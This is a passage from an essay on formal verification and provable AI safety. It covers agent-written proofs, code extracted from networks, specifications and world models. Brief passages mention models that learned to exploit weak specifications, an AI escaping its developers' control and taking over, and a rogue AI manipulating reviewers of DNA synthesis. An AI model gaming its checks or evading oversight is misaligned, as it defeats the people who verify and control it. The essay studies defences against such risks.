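Agents have also taken on longer projects. A team at Microsoft once hoped that AI could write verified versions of the algorithms in a standard computer science textbook, and trained models on more than a million lines of verified code and proofs. The team set the work aside because the models weren't good enough. By March 2026, agents had helped build eight verified libraries, and the team returned to the textbook, according to Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026).

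### Proofs about 123 libraries

In the largest published effort on existing software, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the project, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the paper's authors, had earlier led the work on compact proofs.

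The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. Google runs such tests on widely used open-source software through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and hands it to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the outcome that each test expects into a formal property and proved it for 239 entry points in a few weeks:

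for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code. A fuzzer could never establish this property by trying inputs, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The property is the same for an image decoder as for a program that reads web pages, so the team didn't have to work out what each library was for. That is probably a large part of why the project covered 123 libraries so quickly. Using the same property for every library also limits what the proofs establish, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it.

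Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's checker confirmed them. They concern the compiled program, the instructions that a processor carries out. Quicker methods prove things about a formal version of the code, and those proofs cover the code itself only if the two match. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of some of the company's code in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the need for the formal version to match the code applies regardless.

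A proof about compiled code also doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The programs in Anthropic's project were static, meaning that each file contained the supporting libraries it needed. The memory error in the C++ runtime underneath a verified Lean program was not covered by that program's proof. A proof about a static program's compiled code would cover a comparable error in any code the program includes and uses.

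РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, reports that several hundred hidden bugs were found and gives examples. In one decompression program, a counter could drop below zero, making the program write outside its allotted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary fuzzing would be very unlikely to try. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude patched bugs as it found them and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

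Accounts of the volume of proof differ, perhaps because they count different things. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports 180 million lines in its headline, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines of Rocq. Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines for each entry point. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 60,000 lines for Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of the field.

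The guarantees apply only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. Most phones and laptops use other processor designs, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions of these libraries that most people run. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the entry points never reach. Claude failed to prove the property for some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check them. Anyone who does so still has to trust the model of the processor and of Linux, which a proof checker can't confirm.

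### Signal and cryptographic code

Tegmark's group chose to verify a harder property of less code. It set out to verify the messaging app Signal with the Beneficial AI Foundation, where several of the people behind the vericoding benchmark work. Tegmark said in November 2025 that Signal would be the first formally verified messaging app.

Signal uses curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Much of its work is arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A processor can't hold such a number in one piece, so the library typically stores it as five smaller ones:

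a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄.

The multiplication function is correct if the value of its output always differs from a × b by a multiple of p. Unlike a proof that the code never crashes, a proof of this property shows that the function gives the right answer. Errors in such code tend to involve carries between the pieces, which may go wrong for so few inputs that random tests miss them.

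Tan turned the verification of this library into a test called Dalek-Bench, in which an AI system has to prove facts within a whole project instead of one isolated function. As of May 2026 the preliminary results were weak, and Tan concluded that the system needed better ways to judge its progress and choose its tools. Anthropic's success five months later doesn't necessarily mean that such projects are no longer difficult, since proving that a program never crashes is often easier than proving that its answers are right. A verified messaging app would also need proofs about much more than arithmetic, such as how it stores messages and keeps track of contacts.

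Microsoft has got further with its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, which Windows uses. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties they need. People review the formal version of each published standard and the main properties. Ordinary software, without AI, compiles the code and checks the proofs. Microsoft has released the proofs alongside the code. This division of labour is very close to the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, except that people already knew the algorithms.

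### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence about AI systems' ability to find proofs comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude mainly translated and filled in that argument.

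The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough s. Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part of s is exactly ½ wherever the function equals zero, apart from the points −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be.

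On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. A day later the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

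The organisations had run the proof through Lean's official checker and several independent ones in different programming languages. Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also worked from an export that contained only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with the checkers. These precautions address the kinds of flaw found in Lean's checker four months earlier.

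Some people accepted this proof before they understood it. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, the chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said he didn't understand it yet but thought there was a very good chance that it would satisfy him too, because the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, was more cautious and still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement.

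This is what Tegmark and Omohundro need a checker to do. Nobody had to trust Claude or read 17 million lines. People did have to read the theorem's statement to make sure that it was the Riemann hypothesis, which the joint statement also confirms. The theorem's statement is short, and mathematicians have agreed on it for more than a century.

Software rarely has such a statement. Several start-ups and large AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to apply the same methods to software. Cade Metz writes in The New York Times that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems, partly because software is much messier than mathematics.

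### Proving programs correct and exporting a skill

All of this is good evidence that AI can prove large programs correct, at least for properties that people can state exactly. Tegmark's conjecture concerns a different ability, turning a skill that a network learned in training into a program. The 123 libraries don't test that ability, because people wrote them. The benchmark problems and SymCrypt don't test it either, because people already know how to write such programs and language models have read many of them.

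The Riemann proof comes closer, because Claude helped write down something nobody had known. But Claude produced only a finished proof. The skill of finding proofs stayed in its weights, so someone who wants to prove another theorem has to run Claude again.

A developer could run a powerful model in confinement, have it write a verified compression program or drug-pump controller, and then switch the model off. Tegmark's plan already looks workable for software of this kind, whether or not his conjecture is true. The conjecture matters for tasks that currently require running a neural network each time, such as holding a conversation or spotting a pedestrian in a photograph.

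One way to test whether a model can turn its own skill into code is to have it write a program for a task, then compare how well the model and the program each do the task on their own. On chess, the program might well win, because the model could write a standard search program from what it has read. That wouldn't show that the model had exported its own way of playing, although a customer who only wanted a strong chess program wouldn't care. The test is informative only on tasks for which nobody has published a good program. The model must also be prevented from writing code that trains a new neural network, because that network would be as hard to verify as the original.

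The Breakout experiments by Goworek and colleagues offer a small hint. GPT-6 Astra could write a working network for that simple game but only a poor one for recognising handwritten digits, which Astra itself can presumably read much better. These were only a few attempts at writing weights, which may be harder than writing code, so they don't refute the conjecture. But the result is what one would expect if networks, like people, find it easy to write down rules and hard to write down perceptual skills.

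The closest successes in the other direction are the programs from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. These programs came from trial and error, so they show that a model can help find new algorithms, but not that the algorithms were already in its weights. Both systems also used automatic scoring instead of a specification. A program that detects pedestrians would need a specification before anyone could prove it correct, and "contains a pedestrian" has no agreed definition in terms of pixels.

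## What the extracted code is to be proved against

Proving a program correct requires first stating what it should do. For code extracted from a network, the developer can require that it behave as the network does, that it give the right answers, or only that it never do a particular bad thing. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar distinction between a property, which should always or never be true, and a specification, which describes what the whole system does.

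Suppose a network N gives each photograph of a mole a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for likely melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A clinic refers the patient to a specialist if the score is at least 0.5. Nobody has extracted a readable program from such a network, but suppose someone had extracted a program D from N.

### Behaving as the network does

The developer could require that for every image x,

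D(x) = N(x).

The network N itself serves as the specification, so nobody has to define melanoma. The proof can also allow a small difference between the code's score and N's. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.01, the clinic makes the same decision with either, except possibly when N's score is within 0.01 of the threshold.

This kind of proof is valuable if people already have good reason to trust the network. A hospital that had tried N on thousands of patients could apply the results to D without a new trial. Similarly, CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, comes with a proof that the processor instructions it produces behave as the source code does. If the source code has a mistake, the instructions will have it too.

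Code proved to match a network would also reproduce the network's mistakes. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma network on photographs of moles with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The network wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless moles without ink and 54% of those with it. A program that matched this network on every image would react to ink in the same way, and the proof of the match would still be valid.

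The proof would also be hard to find, because it must cover what N does on every image, and the difficulty of such proofs is a large part of the case for extracting code. One way to avoid this is to extract the code in small steps, each of which provably leaves the function unchanged. Current methods do this for only part of the process. For example, the decompiler for transformers has a proof for its first step but not for the cuts that make the program short enough to be useful.

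### Giving the right answers

Full correctness would require that for every image x,

D(x) ≥ 0.5 exactly if the mole in the photograph is a melanoma.

The second half of this statement is about the mole itself, not the pixels. Doctors determine whether a mole is a melanoma by removing it and examining it under a microscope, and a harmless mole and a melanoma can look alike in a photograph. If two such moles could produce the same image, no program that sees only the image could be right about both, and even a well-written specification would be impossible to satisfy.

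Even a diagnosis made under the microscope can be uncertain. In a 2017 study, Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 187 American pathologists to interpret skin biopsies. In the category that includes early invasive melanoma, only 43% of their readings matched the diagnosis that an expert panel had agreed on.

The developer might instead use a collection of 10,000 photographs with known diagnoses as the definition. A computer can check whether D gets all of them right by running it. But a program that stores those 10,000 answers and calls every other mole harmless would pass too. The developer could also try to prove a claim about future patients, such as that D is right for at least 95% of them. That requires an assumption about how future patients resemble past ones, and anyone who accepts it can estimate the percentage by ordinary testing, without proving anything about the code.

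Programs for sorting and addition can be proved fully correct because the definition of a right answer is short and doesn't depend on how the program finds it. A definition of melanoma in terms of pixels would already be a classifier, and people who knew how to write one would have had little need to train a network. Translation has the same problem, since a translation should mean the same as the original and nobody has a formula for that.

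For some learned skills, though, it's hard to find an answer but easy to recognise one. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but it's much easier to check that 89 times 97 gives that number. Finding mathematical proofs is another such skill, as is packing goods into fewer than a stated number of lorries. Distilled code for these tasks could have an excellent specification.

But when each answer is easy to check, a developer can skip extraction and check the network's answers as they arrive, as mathematicians do with Claude's proofs. Extraction adds most when checking is too slow, or when the system can't tolerate a rejected answer, as with a controller that must respond within milliseconds. Distilled code is therefore both needed and easy to specify for only a fairly narrow set of skills. This set mostly excludes the skills that make neural networks so valuable, such as seeing and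 using language.

### Avoiding particular faults

A developer who can't define the right answer can still prove a partial property. For the mole program, the developer might prove that it never reads outside its own memory, whatever file it receives, or that its score is always between 0 and 1. Anthropic proved properties of this general kind about 123 libraries.

Some partial properties concern the task itself. Turning a square photograph by 90 degrees shouldn't change a diagnosis. Let r stand for a quarter turn and g for any scoring program, and define

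D(x) = [g(x) + g(rx) + g(r²x) + g(r³x)] / 4.

If someone turns the photograph first, the program computes g(rx), g(r²x), g(r³x) and g(r⁴x). Four quarter turns bring the photograph back to where it started, so g(r⁴x) is g(x), and the program averages the same four numbers in a different order. The score is therefore the same. (Computers round when they add, so a careful engineer would use whole numbers to keep the order from changing the last digit.)

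The proof assumes nothing about g, so g could be the original network. Limits on outputs work the same way. If a controller for a drug pump computes a dose d and sends min(d, 10) to the pump, it never requests more than 10 millilitres an hour, however it computed d. These guarantees don't require extracting code from the network.

A useless program can also easily satisfy partial properties. For example, a program that gives every mole a score of 0.9 never changes its answer when someone rotates the photograph. The table shows what each kind of specification would mean for three skills.

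| | Adding binary numbers | Scoring a mole | Translating a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output as the network | Keeps the network's habit of dropping the last carry | Keeps its reaction to ink | Keeps its mistranslations |
| Right answer | The output's value is the sum of the inputs' values | No definition in terms of pixels | No definition in terms of words |
| Example of a partial property | The output contains only zeros and ones | Same score after a quarter turn | Every figure in the original appears in the translation |
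| Useless program with that property | Always answers 0 | Scores every mole 0.9 | Returns the original, untranslated |

A developer can prove many partial properties of a program, and each one rules out some bad programs. For addition, a few of these properties together amount to the full definition. For moles and contracts, the list would always leave something out, and only testing would show whether the program worked well.

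### Specifications written by AI

AI systems that can write verified programs might also write the specifications. VERINA, a benchmark published by Zhe Ye and colleagues in 2025, tests models on 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. A specification counts as correct if it accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. The best model got about half of the specifications right, although fewer than 5% of its proofs worked.

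CLEVER, which Amitayush Thakur and colleagues published the same year, is stricter. The model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. It must then write a program and prove it correct. At first, AI systems completed every step for only one of the 161 problems. By May 2026, in the tests by Sosso and colleagues, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for nearly all of them.

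That is a large improvement, even though "arguably valid" is a weaker claim than a proof of equivalence. But the tasks are short functions whose descriptions largely determine the correct answer, and the researchers had reference specifications to compare with. Nobody can score a machine-written specification for "melanoma" or "faithful translation" this way, because no reference specification exists.

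Specifications can be wrong even for a task as simple as finding the largest number in a list. Suppose a model writes a specification requiring only that the output be at least as large as every entry. For the list 3, 7, 5, the number 7 meets this requirement, but so does any larger number. If the model adds that the output must be one of the entries, only 7 is accepted. But an empty list then has no acceptable output, so no program can satisfy the specification on every list.

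The model might fix this by adding the assumption that the list isn't empty. If it mistakenly writes that the length is more than 0 and less than 1, no list satisfies the assumption. Every program then meets the specification, including one that always crashes, and a proof checker will accept the proof because a claim about all lists of a kind that can't exist is vacuously true.

Software can catch all of these mistakes. It can search for an input that satisfies the assumptions, check that the specification accepts known correct answers, and alter those answers slightly to see whether it still accepts them. These checks are worth doing because the models that Tan trained learned to exploit weak specifications.

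AI can also help people decide what they want. Two models could each write a specification from the same description, then search for an input on which the specifications differ. If one specification requires 0 for an empty list and the other requires an error, a person can choose between them without reading any formulas. This seems a better use of people's time than reviewing pages of logic, although it won't help if both models misread the description in the same way.

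None of these checks shows whether the specification is the one people needed. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that this question is entirely separate from whether a program meets its specification. He writes that in most software the answer depends on how the program interacts with the outside world, so the question is not directly technical and a better programming language won't easily settle it.

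### Bugs in verified software

Wi-Fi security is an example of a proof that was correct but left something out. Researchers had proved that when a device joins a network protected by WPA2, the standard that most networks used, the "handshake" between them keeps the encryption key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that violates neither property. It tricks the device into reinstalling a key it is already using, which resets a counter whose values must never repeat and lets the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The proofs didn't cover when a device installs its key.

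That proof was about a protocol, but verified programs have similar problems. Also in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

CompCert's record is similar and, on the whole, encouraging. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them on randomly generated programs. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts without proofs and in the formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. They found no wrong output from the verified middle part of the compiler after about six years of processor time. The proofs worked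 very well for what they covered, but they didn't cover everything a user would expect from a "verified compiler".

Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, but in November 2026 he argued for abolishing the phrase "formally verified software", because people mean many different things by it. He prefers to say that someone has verified certain properties of a certain program, and wants each such claim to list what people proved and what they had to trust.

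Keles points out that a person can easily confirm a bug report, whereas a claim that something holds for every input may fail because of a mistake in any definition it relies on. A checker can confirm the proof, but people have to judge the definitions, the formal model of the machine and the checker itself.

Until recently, readers also had an informal protection against trivial specifications. Verifying a system took experts years, their reputations depended on it, and other researchers reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than the small community of experts can review. The problem is real even if his figure is wrong, because a proof checker gives the same message for a weak specification as for a strong one.

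He also thinks correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe precisely, and a user interface to the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. People can still prove some things about the seat, but he considers verifying the whole seat hopeless. Most of the skills a chatbot learns are much more like the seat than the engine.

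### Starting with what people can specify

Advocates of provable safety reply that much can be done before anyone has to define melanoma. Omohundro gives the example of a proof that a system doesn't leak cryptographic keys. He writes that people can already produce such proofs, but that the work is so laborious they usually try only when the stakes are high. He expects AI to make these proofs fast and cheap, and wants to begin with the hardware that AI runs on, so that people can control how much computing power AI systems get and whether those systems can copy themselves.

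Cryptography is a good place to start because published standards define exactly what its functions should output. Engineers have been verifying cryptographic code for years. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes five years of this work by the company Galois on systems in demanding industrial use. Most of the difficulties it discusses are engineering problems, such as how to build and deploy the proofs.

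Access control also has exact definitions. Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules, allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. This principle is nearly a full specification. Amazon's engineers wrote a formal model of Cedar in Lean, proved that the model obeys the principle, and compared the model with the working code on huge numbers of random inputs. They reported that the proofs had uncovered four bugs and the testing another 21. The proofs can't show that a company has chosen sensible rules, so Cedar would still enforce a rule that lets all staff read everyone's salary.

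People invented encryption standards and access rules, so they could define them exactly. Nobody invented melanoma.

Proving a partial property can also prevent a lot of harm when the same fault appears in many programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors, though the figure appears to come from large C and C++ projects, so the share across all software may be lower. The essay also lists authentication bypasses and race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program run. Suitable verification tools are sometimes lacking and can be expensive to use, according to the essay.

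*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds an argument specific to advanced AI. Securing the power grid beyond what ordinary threats justify might make it harder for an AI system that had escaped its developers' control to take over. The essay cites Project Everest, a long research effort to verify the software behind secure web connections, and expresses hope that AI could do comparable work in far less time. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher of the research organisation RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud business also recommend formal methods for protecting critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. They discuss extending these methods to checks on company policies and, eventually, guardrails for AI agents.

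The advocates have so far been right that AI would become good at proving theorems. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. AI has since done much better than that, and writing specifications is now more of a bottleneck than finding proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* treats writing specifications as an open research problem. Its guiding questions include how people and AI can write and review formal documents together, and how to widen the range of systems whose safety requirements can be stated formally.

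This is a strong case for verified infrastructure but a weaker one for code distillation, because people already know how to write encryption software and access checks and don't need to extract them from a network. The best candidates for extraction are probably small trained controllers for which engineers can already write useful conditions, like the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use verified infrastructure even against threats that are hard to define. In one scenario, terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop this at every stage. For the machine that makes the DNA, the easiest specification is that it never starts without a valid signature from an approved reviewer. This specification is about digital signatures, and engineers could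 prove that the machine meets it. But someone still has to decide which sequences are dangerous, and the reviewer may well use a neural network to do it.

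## What a proof about code says about the physical world

A proof that a DNA synthesis machine never starts without a valid signature covers only the machine's program. Preventing someone from making a deadly virus also depends on who holds the signing key and whether the machine produces the molecule specified in the program. To show that a correct program leads to a safe outcome, engineers need a world model of the machine's surroundings.

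The drug pump shows how this works. Suppose each millilitre contains 1 milligram of the drug, so that the limit of 10 millilitres an hour is also a limit of 10 milligrams an hour. To prove anything about the patient, engineers also need an equation for the drug in the patient's blood. A simple one is

V × (rise in c per hour) = d − r × c,

where c is the concentration in milligrams per litre, d is the dose in milligrams an hour, V is the volume in litres that the drug spreads through, and r is the number of litres that the body clears of the drug each hour.

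If r is 5, the body removes 10 milligrams an hour once c reaches 2. The pump can't add more than that, so a concentration that starts at zero never goes above 2 milligrams per litre. Like the proof about sorting, this argument uses an invariant, and it covers all future hours.

But a patient with failing kidneys might clear only 2 litres an hour, and the concentration could reach 5. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that r is 5. Engineers could assume only that r is at least 1, which covers far more patients. To keep the concentration below 2, they would have to limit the dose to 2 milligrams an hour. In a patient whose r is 5, the concentration would never get above 0.4, which may be too low to help.

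### The three parts of a guarantee

In the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, the equation is the world model and "c never goes above 2" is the specification. The third part, a verifier, produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where possible.

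Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how likely they are to work.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
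| Specification (0–7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks decide what some of the words refer to | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for failures that also looks at the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The proof of MIPS's adder is at about level 9, because a machine checked it and its world model assumes little more than that the computer works.

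A high grade on one part doesn't make up for a low grade on another. For example, a level 1 world model is a simulator that is itself a trained black box. Even a perfect proof that relies on such a simulator shows only what the simulator would predict, and nobody knows when its predictions are wrong.

People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model instead allow a set of possible behaviours and that the proof cover all of them. For example, a proof about a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to step in any direction at up to three metres a second. The guarantee then doesn't depend on predicting what the pedestrian will do, but the car may have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

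They also explain how to allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the pump makes one decision a minute and the world model is wrong at most once in a million minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a year is only about 59%. To guarantee 99.99%, the model could be wrong no more than about once in five billion steps. Nobody can prove a figure like that about a patient's body. Engineers would have to estimate it from data, and they would again face the difficulty of ruling out rare failures by testing. An adversary could make errors more frequent by steering towards situations in which the model is wrong, so the error rate in ordinary use may not predict the error rate under attack.

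Partly for this reason, they recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations stop matching the world model. A developer can also keep n small by deploying a system for a short period and requiring a new proof before extending the deployment.

### Are the alternatives inadequate?

In their abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues say they argue that their approach is necessary and the main alternatives are inadequate. In the body of the paper, they conclude more cautiously that the approach "may be necessary", and they want it to be part of a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability.

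They are right that testing assumes future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but a world model learned from data depends on similar assumptions. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory. This is good evidence for using theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers reduced failures with approximate equations, materials tests and generous safety margins.

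They also describe one alternative that could provide guarantees, which is close to code distillation: extracting a readable policy from a network and proving things about it directly. They suspect this will often be harder than building a world model, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But they regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by field.

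In their view, this alternative needs no separate world model. That is true only if the specification is about the program's outputs. By their own argument, proving that an extracted drug-pump program never harms the patient would also require the equation for the patient's blood.

### A DNA machine that refuses dangerous sequences

A DNA synthesis machine takes a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and builds the molecule. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". That could mean two very different theorems. The easier one is about permission:

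For every sequence q, if the machine makes q, then it has received a signature s for which Verify(K, q, s) is true.

Here K is the public key of a review board, and Verify is the standard calculation that checks a signature against a key. To prove this, engineers would have to show that no path through the program reaches the instruction that starts the synthesis unless Verify has returned true, and that q can't change between the check and the synthesis. Otherwise an attacker could submit an approved sequence, wait for the check, and overwrite it in memory with a different one.

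The harder theorem is about harm:

For every sequence q that the machine makes, the risk that someone could use q to cause disease is below a stated bound.

Engineers could probably prove the first theorem with existing tools. It reaches the real world only through several assumptions:

- Biology: the board never approves a dangerous sequence. This includes sequences that are harmless alone but that someone could join together in a laboratory, since the theorem considers one sequence at a time.
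- Sensors: the machine makes what the program asks for. If someone swaps the bottles that supply A and G, an order for AACG produces GGCA. An attacker could submit a scrambled version of a virus that looks like nonsense to the reviewers, and let the swapped bottles unscramble it. A sensor could check the contents of each bottle, but then the proof would depend on the sensor.
- Hardware: the processor runs the program as its formal description requires, and nobody bypasses it by wiring the valves to another computer.
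- People: nobody tricks, bribes or threatens the people who hold the signing key, and nobody builds or buys a machine without the check.

Tegmark and Omohundro know about most of these problems. They list valid sensors among the unsolved challenges and suggest comparing several sensors, because an attacker could hack a single camera. They want hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, ideally with a proof that it would detect every physically possible attack. They concede that such a device could become a target for anyone who just wants to disable it. They also describe an attack that a proof about the program would not cover, in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door.

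How much the hardware assumptions matter depends on the attacker. An AI system that can only send orders over the internet can't swap bottles or rewire valves, so the theorem would give almost complete protection against it unless it could manipulate the reviewers. The theorem gives much less protection against someone who has the machine on their own bench.

The second theorem drew the criticism. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of Hypothesis, said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

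Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that determines which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of allowed sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and wanted to ensure that a rogue AI couldn't make anything else. This is a convincing defence of the machine, but their 2023 paper also says that AI systems for biochemical design wouldn't produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". The DNA example in the 2024 framework paper, which both men co-wrote, calls for an AI system that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a bound, with "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" as its world model. Hatfield-Dodds was therefore criticising something the advocates had written, and Omohundro defended only the easier theorem, that the machine makes nothing outside the allowed list.

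### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees, and that even if they did, engineers would rarely have good enough data about the starting conditions. He expects that guarantees will, at best, cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

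Omohundro disagreed about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws completely describe everything in ordinary human experience and hold even at energies far above those of any chemical reaction. Other readers disputed whether this helps, because even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate most everyday events from them. One reader pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure without observing it. Engineers measure such things instead, and use different approximations for different problems.

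The framework paper concedes Dickson's point about starting conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine, so researchers would have to infer those facts from data.

Omohundro also argued that a proof needn't predict what a system will do in detail. Take a weight of mass m that bounces on a spring of stiffness k without friction. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, its energy is

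E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy never changes, and neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). That limit holds forever, and proving it doesn't require calculating where the weight will be at any moment. The proof about the drug pump worked the same way. For systems with such a simple invariant, as many machines have, this answers Dickson's claim about short periods. A critic replied that complex networks that think and plan are unlikely to have such an invariant. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict, but said people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

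Omohundro also wrote that people trust the world's bridges, of which there are about five million, because engineers have precise design rules. He argued that AI could translate those rules into a language such as Lean and prove that a new design follows them. Another commenter answered that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro accepted that today's practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said engineers therefore need proofs that cover every attack open to a given class of adversary. But such a proof needs a complete description of those attacks, which is much harder to write for a bridge than the design rules are.

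The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in March 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is hopelessly complicated in a model based on fundamental physics, and trivial in one based on the circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but can limit their probability and the damage they do. He suggested an anchor that drops automatically when the ship's systems fail. That is sensible, but the probabilities would come from records of how often generators fail, and Dickson's point is that such figures are estimates.

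Dickson also doubted that AI would dramatically improve formal modelling before it was too late. AI has since become very good at finding proofs, but his objection was mostly about models of things like bodies or power grids. AI has yet to show comparable progress in building such models that deserve as much trust as the proofs.

### Does the framework only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a developer who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince people that the world model is accurate enough. He thinks the proof moves the problem without solving it. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

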